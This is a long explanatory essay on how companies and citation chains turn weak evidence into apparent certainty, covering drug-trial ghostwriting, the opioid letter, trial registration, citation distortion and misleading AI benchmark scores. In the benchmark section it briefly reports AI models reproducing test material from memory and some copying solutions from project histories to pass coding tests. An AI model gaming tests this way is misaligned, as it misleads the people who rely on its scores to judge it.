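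The details usually become public only through lawsuits. Among the best-documented cases is Prempro, a hormone treatment for the menopause. During litigation over the drug, the journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* persuaded a court to release about 1,500 documents. *Ghostwriting* (2009), the journal's editorial on them, describes a thread in which a writing company was commissioned to produce a manuscript that would appear under an academic's name. According to *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011), Adriane Fugh-Berman, who made the first scholarly study of the documents, concluded that marketing messages in respected journals had "almost certainly" helped to put millions of women on hormones they had no medical need for. The documents are strong evidence of how the articles were produced but weaker evidence of how many prescriptions resulted, because doctors had other reasons to favour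 hormones at the time.

Nobody knows how much of the literature companies produced in this way. *A portrait of commissioned literature* collects the estimates:

- Researchers who compared the protocols of 44 Danish industry trials with the published articles found unnamed contributors in 75% of them.
- In a survey of people who had published in six medical journals in 1996, the answers implied that 11% of the papers had ghostwriters.
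- Working from a document that emerged in a lawsuit against Pfizer, Sismondo estimated that communications firms had managed between 18% and 40% of the articles on Zoloft, an antidepressant.

The figures are old and measure different things. The Danish study counted uncredited statisticians, for example, while the survey relied on authors admitting that someone else had done the writing.

Ghostwriting is a problem because the academic's name leads readers to think that an independent expert has examined the data and stands behind the conclusions. The article may still be correct, and many researchers could use help with their prose. Standard Chemical got the same benefit from Boltwood's name when it sold radium fertiliser, although Boltwood had at least worked on the radium. In the worst cases, the academic had little to do with either the trial or the article, and nobody outside the company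 was in a position to object. Litigation over citalopram, another antidepressant, showed that Forest Laboratories employees had published conclusions about its benefits and safety that the trial data could not support.

### Five sentences about addiction

In 1980 *The New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who had reviewed the records of 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioids. They found four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The letter gave almost no detail about their method. It covered only people who took the drugs in hospital, often briefly and under supervision, so it had no bearing on the risk of addiction for people who take opioids at home for years to treat chronic pain.

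In 2017 Leung and colleagues, a Canadian team, published an analysis of every citation of the letter they could find. There were 608, an unusually large number for such a short letter. Inverse reports that 439 of the citing articles, or 72%, used it as evidence that opioids were safe. According to The Washington Times (2017), 491 of them, or 81%, did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Some authors went far beyond what the letter said. One, quoted by CBS News, wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

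The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* reports that manufacturers often cited the letter to persuade doctors that opioids were safe. Citations rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. In 2007, OxyContin's maker and three of its executives pleaded guilty to federal charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. The letter was useful to salespeople partly because a doctor who looked it up would find a real letter by independent researchers in a leading medical journal. Jick has since said that he regrets how people used it.

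The letter's effect is harder to determine. Leung and colleagues wrote, with suitable caution, that they "believe" the pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries. Citation counts don't show which prescriptions doctors would have withheld without the letter. Some of the rise in citations after 1995 must also reflect the growing number of articles about opioids.

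The 2017 news reports show that this sort of error can easily arise without a salesperson's help. The Monitor reported that all of the nearly 40,000 patients had received the drugs, but Becker, a Yale physician, noted in the *BMJ* that only about a third had. Inverse summarised the letter as a claim about patients with chronic pain, the same misreading that the Canadians had just documented.

### Before and after registration

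The main remedy for selective publication is the trial register, a public list in which researchers describe a trial before it starts and name its primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment. Anyone can then see that the trial exists and compare the planned outcome with the published one. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many drug and device trials and also required summary results.

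*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

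Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without registration, researchers might have been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results. Many could then have reported a success, and the later trials' results might have looked much like those of the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. Since every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall equally well. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause, because about three-fifths of the trials in each period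 used a placebo.

The early and later trials on their list also differed in what they measured, but this explains little of the fall in successes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measurements such as artery width, blood pressure or weight. Only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of that sort. The rest counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, and preventing those is harder for a drug than improving a measurement. Even among the trials that counted events, though, successes fell from seven out of 14 to one out of 21.

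Very large trials often fail to show a significant benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* describes 120 of them, of which only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Large heart trials may simply have come to resemble other very large trials. Registration probably contributed to the gap between 57% and 8%, but the whole gap can't be attributed to it. A government agency also ran or supervised these heart trials, which makes them poorly suited to showing the effects of marketing, although companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the later 25.

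There is better evidence on companies' own trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the antidepressant comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. They again had the FDA's files, so they could see what the journals had left out instead of guessing from a change in the success rate. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 new trials positive, about the same share as before, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the 15 failures, seven (47%) were published as failures, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same method. The exaggeration in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

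Some selective reporting continued. Six of the failed trials were never published, and five of those tested a single drug, vilazodone. The manufacturer of another drug, desvenlafaxine, had two failed trials, which were published as one article reporting a positive result. The article pooled the two trials and changed how patients who dropped out were handled. Without that change, the pooled result would not have been significant either. For the two newest drugs, however, the journal articles matched the FDA's files on every trial.

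Four drugs is a small sample, and other things changed besides registration. Antidepressant makers had faced lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity, some of it from the 2008 study. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part but accept that reporting might have improved without them.

### Switched outcomes and missing results

Registration only makes a switched outcome visible, and someone still has to check for it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 with its protocol or register entry. They counted an outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors had declared the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The articles reported 76% of the primary outcomes correctly but only 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 undeclared new outcomes.

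The team wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the five journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* printed most of its letters after an average delay of 150 days. *The New England Journal* did have the best record of the five on primary outcomes, with 27 of 28 correctly reported. Its editors told the team that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, even though all five journals had endorsed a guideline that asks trial reports to include every outcome set in advance.

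The problem extends beyond those six weeks. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles covering more than 6,000 studies and estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. The rate was not detectably linked to an article's publication year. Many of the articles did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so some of these discrepancies are harmless, but others probably are not. Prieto and colleagues cite a study of 389 trials, which found that trials with altered primary outcomes reported larger benefits than the rest.

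Some researchers register their trials too late to prevent selective reporting. A researcher who registers after seeing the results can name whichever outcome came out best as the primary one. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials in digestive and liver medicine published between 2017 and 2021. Researchers had registered 312 of them, 63 of them retrospectively.

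Legal requirements to report results have worked better, where they apply. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. After five years, 19% had released no results in any form, and fewer than half had posted a summary on the register. In earlier research that the study cites, 77% of trials under a US reporting mandate had posted one. The two groups differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a duty to report has some effect even when the penalties are weak.

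In the United States, the penalties for failing to report trial results have been very weak. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, companies and universities had run up more than $5 billion in potential fines that the government had not collected. The FDA doesn't publish a running record of who complies, so a group at Oxford University publishes one on the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. The FDA does send warnings, as it did in October 2026 to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, about results they had failed to report (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

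Commercial interest cannot be the only reason trial results go unreported. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that companies and other private sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of their French trials that finished in 2021, while public institutions did so for only 21%. A university team that never gets round to posting a null result has nothing to sell, but it leaves the same gap in the evidence as a company would.

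Payment disclosures have made it clearer who funds research, but not which results to doubt. Among the heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, only one of the 30 early articles reported a financial tie between an author and industry. After 2000, every article with a disclosure section named at least one author who had consulted for a company. A disclosure that appears in every article can't help a doctor choose between them, and nearly all of the post-2000 trials had found no benefit anyway.

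Disclosure and registration do not stop a company from choosing a weak comparator or an easy endpoint, as long as it records the choice beforehand. Among the most-cited industry-sponsored trials of 2019 to 2022, 359 of 409 had full protocols that readers could consult. Of those 359, 90% favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of the 50 without available protocols, a difference that could be due to chance. The protocol does at least let readers see which comparator drug the company chose, and at what dose.

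## How does repetition turn a claim into a fact?

Most of the articles that cited Porter and Jick's letter didn't mention that its patients were in hospital. An author who relied on one of those articles without reading the letter would not have known this. Much of ordinary science relies on secondhand citation in the same way, usually without harm, and sociologists have described the process in detail.

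### How a statement loses its qualifiers

In the mid-1970s the French sociologist Bruno Latour spent nearly two years in a Californian laboratory that studied the brain's hormones. *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*, a chapter of Latour and Woolgar's book *Laboratory Life*, describes the work there through a fictional observer. He can't follow the science, so he sorts the sentences in the laboratory's papers by their grammar. He looks for modalities, phrases that qualify a statement by pointing to its source or to the state of the evidence. For example, "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X" has a modality that "The structure of GH.RH is X" lacks.

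The observer sorts statements into five types, from guesses to assumptions so familiar that nobody states them. The table applies these types to an invented company that sells software for checking contracts.

| Type | Form of the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture | "The company reports that, in its own test, the model found 94% of the errors in 200 contracts, so it may be able to review contracts as well as a junior lawyer." |
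| 2 | A claim, with a remark about the evidence | "There is some evidence, mainly from the company's test, that the model reviews contracts as well as a junior lawyer." |
| 3 | An assertion with a source attached | "According to a recent report, the model reviews contracts as well as a junior lawyer." |
| 4 | A plain assertion, as in a textbook | "AI reviews contracts as well as a junior lawyer." |
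| 5 | An unstated assumption | "Law schools should admit fewer students, since firms will need fewer junior lawyers." |

Each writer in this chain shortens the previous version a little, and none of them has to lie. A reader who doubts the advice to law schools in the last row must first notice that it depends on a claim about contracts, and then find out where that claim came from.

The claim has also become broader. If the company's staff planted the errors themselves, the test showed how well one model finds planted errors, but the fourth row is about AI in general and everything a junior lawyer does with a contract. Latour and Woolgar's types describe the loss of qualifiers but not this broadening, which can happen even when a writer keeps the words "according to the company".

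Scientists want the qualifiers on their claims to disappear. Those in the hormone laboratory wanted colleagues to use a result as an established fact, preferably while citing the paper it came from. Latour and Woolgar followed one of the laboratory's papers, on a substance that lowers growth hormone in rats, and counted 62 citations from 53 papers between 1974 and 1977. Thirty-one used the conclusion as a fact in an introduction. Four papers confirmed it with new data, and one raised doubts about a measurement.

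A scientist can also put qualifiers back into a claim. One member of the laboratory interrupted a colleague's account of an experiment to object that "we cannot be sure" what it had measured. For four decades, tobacco companies raised similar doubts about the evidence on smoking.

A qualifier can also strengthen a statement. Latour and Woolgar point out that a reference can reduce confidence, by reminding readers that particular people made the claim, or increase it, by showing that the claim has some support. Similarly, "the company reports" can make one reader trust a figure more, because the company knows its model best, and another trust it less, because the company is selling the model. We can't predict a phrase's effect from its grammar alone.

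In *Science in Action*, Latour invents another example to show how later writers can strengthen or weaken a claim. The claim is that new Soviet missiles are accurate to 100 metres. One writer treats it as fact and argues that American missile silos are no longer safe, so the country needs a new weapon, the MX. Readers of this version ask where to put the MX. Another writer traces the claim to a dying agent, who had heard in bars that some officers thought some missiles might land within 100 to 1,000 metres of the target in ideal test conditions. This version leads readers to ask how the CIA gathers its information.

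Latour concludes that "the status of a statement depends on later statements". He is right if "status" means whether people treat the statement as settled. But later statements don't change where the missile in his example lands, and they don't change whether a vendor's claim is true, however many people doubt or repeat it.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote a history of missile guidance systems and became interested in who believed the accuracy figures. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to assume that the people closest to a technology trust it most. The trough is a dip in a graph of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the work of producing knowledge about it. The people who build and test the technology are closest to that work, and they are fairly uncertain because they know how much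 judgement went into the results. People who are committed to the technology and rely on it, but did not do the testing, are in the trough and are the most certain. The people furthest away distrust the institutions behind the technology or favour a rival, and they are the most uncertain.

Nuclear weapons designers are a good example of uncertainty among the people closest to a technology. Their field is well established, yet in interviews described in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they stressed that knowing how the weapons would perform depended on human judgement. MacKenzie adds that they may have had their own reasons for stressing this, and the claim does give the government a reason to keep employing them.

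The engineer who built the test for the contract software may remember that two lawyers disagreed about what counted as an error, and that the team threw out the contracts the lawyers couldn't agree on. The partner at the law firm that bought the software has seen "94%" on a slide. If the partner repeats the figure to clients, they will hear it from someone who sounds surer than the engineer would. MacKenzie's work on computer accidents suggests that this matters, because too much confidence that a system was correct seems to have contributed to several of them.

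Some evidence suggests that people can misjudge an AI tool they use every day. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they believed they had been 20% faster. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had expected gains of 38% to 39%.

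The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the trial doesn't show whether today's AI slows anyone down. It also fits the trough only loosely, because it measured optimism, which is not quite the same as certainty, and because machine-learning experts are not remote from the technology.

The trough is a general pattern with exceptions, and the people inside it are sometimes right. People at the far end can be too uncertain, as Garibay-Petersen and colleagues were when they underestimated how quickly AI would improve. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model may have good reason to be more confident than any outsider. The pattern is still a reason to ask the people who ran a test about it, rather than the people who bought the product.

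### One muscle disease and 242 papers

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one medical claim through all the articles that made it. The claim was that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a disease that damages the muscles, the muscle fibres produce β amyloid, and that this protein, known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, injures the fibres. At least 200 articles had presented this as likely or established, and it was guiding research and treatment trials.

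Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, searched PubMed, the main index of medical articles, up to October 2007. He found 242 papers that addressed the claim and recorded each statement about it and the citations given for that statement. Of the 675 citations, 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. He then sorted the distortions he found into three kinds.

**Citation bias** means systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. Four papers had experimental data supporting the β amyloid claim, and six had data that weakened or refuted it. The supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the other six papers received 6%. The neglected evidence included results from three independent laboratories, which found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of 35 patients. In the other seven they found five or fewer, although a typical biopsy contains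 thousands of fibres.

Two more of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, so the bias was against the findings, not the researchers. One reported that immune cells produced the protein, and did so in other inflammatory muscle diseases too. Its authors never cited those data again, though they cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times.

**Amplification** means spreading a claim by citing papers that contain no data about it. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If twenty papers cite a review that cites four experiments, there are eighty two-step paths but still only four experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. The critical side had 28 paths. Four review articles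 by one research group were on 95% of all the paths.

**Invention** means creating a fact through citation. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage, so a type 1 statement had become a type 3 statement without any new experiment. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation. Invention also includes these practices:

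- Citation diversion changes the meaning of the source. One paper had found no β amyloid or its parent protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation.
- In a dead end citation, the cited paper doesn't address the point at all. Of 37 citations for the idea that the protein accumulates early, nine were of this kind.
- Back door invention presents conference abstracts as if they were full, peer-reviewed papers. Greenberg found 17 such citations.

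To see how much the citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a version of the network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical findings available at the time. He ranked the papers by authority, using a method like those search engines use for web pages. In the real network, all ten of the most authoritative papers supported the claim. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too.

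Greenberg ran no experiments to test whether the claim was true, and the dispute continued after the study. In *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* (2015), Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues argued for the opposite order, with inflammation coming before degeneration. Greenberg also studied only one claim, so the results can't show how common such distortions are. Sorting the statements took judgement, though a second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data.

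Greenberg's account doesn't involve any companies, but researchers did have funding to gain. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals under freedom of information law, and eight contained citation bias or invention. Repeating an accepted claim can make a proposal look well founded, even if the applicant doesn't know about the contrary evidence.

Citation bias can also be accidental. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on scientific bias, a language researcher admits to giving talks for a year or two that cited three twin studies that agreed, while forgetting a fourth that disagreed. The researcher knew the fourth study well and had worked with its authors.

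Anyone who searched PubMed could have found the six neglected papers that Greenberg identified, but if an AI company runs ten tests and publishes four, even a careful reader can't find the other six tests.

### Counting one report five times

Repetition misleads people partly because agreement between sources is often good evidence. We can tell when it is from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely we would be to see a piece of evidence if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a company could publish a favourable test report 60% of the time if its claim were true, and 20% of the time if it were false. The report would then have a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3.

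To update a belief, we multiply its odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Someone who thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false starts at odds of 1 to 1. Reading the report, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75% confidence. Now suppose the person instead reads several news articles that repeat the report, and mistakes each one for separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.

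| Articles read | Odds if each counts as new evidence | Resulting confidence | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 75% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 75% |

Readers make a mistake if they multiply the odds by 3 again for each article that repeats the report. Journalists who don't check the report will repeat it whether or not the claim is true, so each of their articles has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

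Further articles add evidence if the journalists check the claim. Suppose each of the five journalists has a different expert try the product, and the story still runs 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Each article then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds rise from 3 to 1 after the original report to 3 × 1.5⁵, or about 23 to 1, which is a confidence of roughly 96%. Without those checks, the same five headlines would leave confidence at 75%.

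Even 75% is too high if the company chose its best result. The figures of 60% and 20% assume a single test. A company that runs three independent tests and publishes if any succeeds will have a favourable report 94% of the time when the claim is true, and 49% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.9, and the justified confidence to 66%. With ten tests, the justified confidence is 53%, barely above the 50% that was justified before the report.

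Scientific studies can be hard to count for the same reason. Greenberg's four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) raised the problem for climate models, which may agree because their makers built them in similar ways, and concluded that "agreement without independence is not confirmatory".

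### The 34% statistic

According to a widely repeated statistic, language models are "34% more likely" to use words such as "definitely" and "certainly" when they are wrong. Those who repeat it usually credit "MIT research, January 2025". Ashton, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, followed the references back and found that Suprmind, which repeated the figure in 2026, cited a 2025 page by All About AI that gave no source.

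In Greenberg's terms this is amplification, because the cited page repeats the claim without any data. The credit to MIT is a modality that adds weight because it attributes the work to a famous university, but it gives no author or title that readers could look up. Ashton's search can't prove that no such study exists, but it shows that the chain she followed gives readers no reason to believe the number.

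It isn't even clear what the number measures. If it compares wrong answers with right ones, and models use confident words in 50% of their right answers, then they use such words in 67% of their wrong answers. If models use confident words in only 10% of their right answers, the figure for wrong answers is 13.4%. The second difference would be hard for a user to notice.

Ashton does not dispute the broader problem. She cites research by Steyvers and colleagues (2024) and Cash and colleagues (2025) showing that the confidence a model expresses is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. That research probably makes the statistic easier to believe, but it doesn't support the 34% figure. It is also unclear who first published the number or what they stood to gain. The case shows how repetition can give a number authority, but without a known interested source it doesn't meet the definition of manufactured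 certainty.

### When writers can drop the qualifiers

Research would stop if every writer had to recheck every source. In the hormone laboratory, a scientist mentioned in passing how rats behave in "the grid test", and a colleague from another field asked what that was. The scientist explained that a rat on a certain kind of drug stays where it is on a vertical wire mesh, while an untreated rat climbs down. One such question is useful, but the two would never get to the new result if the scientist had to defend every term.

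*The core of the matter*, a study of how scientists decide whether to trust physical samples, gives three reasons why nobody can check everything behind a piece of scientific knowledge: there is too much to check, outsiders can't see how the work was done, and the organisation that did it may want to hide how messy and disputed the work was. All three apply to a vendor's unpublished tests. The first two explain why people have to rely on trust, but the third is a reason to be careful about giving it.

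Latour suggests treating a statement as a fact once scientists have stopped arguing about it, because by then disputing it takes more resources than an ordinary person has. MacKenzie quotes the advice but doesn't think analysts should stop examining settled knowledge so easily. The advice is also harder to apply to vendor claims, because a new claim may go undisputed only because nobody outside the company has been able to test it. There was hardly any argument in Greenberg's network either. Other researchers didn't mention the six critical papers, let alone refute them.

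Whether someone can still raise doubts isn't a good test either, because a clever lawyer can raise them about almost any result. MacKenzie notes that defence lawyers can undermine chemists who identify illegal drugs by routine methods, even when there is no scientific controversy about those methods.

It is more useful to ask whether people who could have shown the claim to be false have had a proper chance to do so. A mathematician who uses a computer-checked theorem doesn't need to name the company whose model found the proof, because anyone can run the check. Several law firms could test the contract software on their own old contracts with errors that are now known. If the model found about 94% of those errors too, a writer could reasonably drop "the company reports". But if all the contracts were in English, the writer should still say so until someone has tested the model in another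 language.

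## How can accurate benchmark scores give a wrong picture?

A benchmark score depends on choices that a launch chart rarely shows. Researchers write or collect the questions, and a company then decides which benchmarks to mention, which version of its model to test, what software and how many attempts to give it, and which competitors to compare it with. Even if every number is accurate, readers can believe that a model is better than it is, or that it is good at something nobody tested.

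### From an ability to a list of questions

Nobody can measure "mathematical reasoning" directly, so benchmark makers choose a task and a scoring rule to stand for it. GSM8K, an early benchmark, uses school word problems and counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the key. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well their makers had chosen tasks and scoring rules.

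About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different researchers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% used only questions that were easily available, and another 27% did so in part. Such questions can have quirks that suited their original purpose. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles problems with awkward numbers.

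Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the other papers couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

These percentages depend on judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also covers conference papers up to 2024, so it describes how researchers build benchmarks in general, not the particular benchmarks that companies advertise.

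### Broken tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in an open-source software project. The model sees a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers removed faulty tasks from an older set. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

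Some of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. Engineers examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, but the flawed ones among them alone make up about 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score about 84% unless it also passed some of the flawed tests.

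The other reason was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test material. OpenAI probed its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. The flawed tests lowered scores while contamination raised them, so it was hard to tell whether a score near 80% overstated or understated a model's ability.

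OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

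If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were too lenient to catch incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Even a change from failing every broken task to passing them all would explain only about 30 of the 57 points gained, though copying may have helped on sound tasks too.

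OpenAI deserves credit for publishing evidence against a benchmark it had created and another it had recommended. But developers who followed its advice in February reported scores for more than four months on a test with similar faults.

Keeping the test questions secret is one remedy for contamination. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI companies, customers and regulators. In the simulation, secret test sets narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and the results can't show what would happen in the real market.

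### Which benchmarks reach the announcement

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 prominent developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in a single release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed. A customer comparing two models will often find that their developers reported different benchmarks.

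Developers also gave the same test different labels. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a coding test, but developers presented it that way in only 53.7% of the announcements. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A new label doesn't change the score, but "reasoning" suggests a much broader ability than writing short programs.

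The popular tests of general knowledge are narrower than they sound. About three-quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular. Among those five, Humanity's Last Exam is 41% mathematics, and GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology. GPQA Diamond's makers wanted to help researchers study how people can supervise an AI whose answers even experts struggle to check, but developers use it to measure how much a model knows or how well it reasons.

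Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Of the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

Developers kept using Humanity's Last Exam after errors in it were reported. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that published studies contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam that Baack and colleagues counted came after that report.

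Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements are more "flexible narrative devices" than standard measurements. Their data fit this reading, but much of the variety in benchmarks has ordinary causes. A video generator and a programming assistant need different tests, and recently developed abilities, such as planning a long task, need new ones. The study also left out system cards, which often contain further results. One researcher categorized the benchmarks, although the other two reviewed the choices.

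The study also can't show how many bad scores companies withheld, because only the companies know. They do publish some bad scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a major new model, includes a table in which Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, lower than the 65.0% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### The best of ten equal models

Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions of a model and pick one. Suppose a company has ten candidates that would each answer 70% of all possible questions of a certain kind correctly, and it tests each on 500 such questions. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically falls from the true figure, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true figure, or roughly 3 points. The company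 can then accurately report that its chosen model scored 73% on the test, even though the model's true figure is 70%, the same as the other nine.

The gain is smaller in practice because the candidates usually answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't help any candidate stand out. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to about 2.2 points.

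This became a public dispute in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turned the votes into a ranking that companies and journalists followed closely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions there without being required to make every result public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

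The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second experiment, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

The organisation behind the ranking, then called LMArena, first replied that it published a score only for the model that a company released. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this answer, which he thought skipped over the paper's point that a company that has seen every score can release the highest-scoring model.

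LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* made stronger objections. It argued that the two copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. LMArena estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that the advantage would fade as new votes came in. It also objected that the result of a simulation in the paper depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from twenty.

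LMArena was probably right that the gain was small. On the Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means voters prefer a model about 51.6% of the time. But Singh and colleagues were right that it could matter, because the models' scores were so close that a 17-point difference moved a model past four others. Their point holds even if the difference is noise, because a company that picks its highest score is taking advantage of noise.

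The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks a score from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that releases a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. Companies can still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately, so readers don't know how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues had called for every score to be published.

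### One success in ten tests

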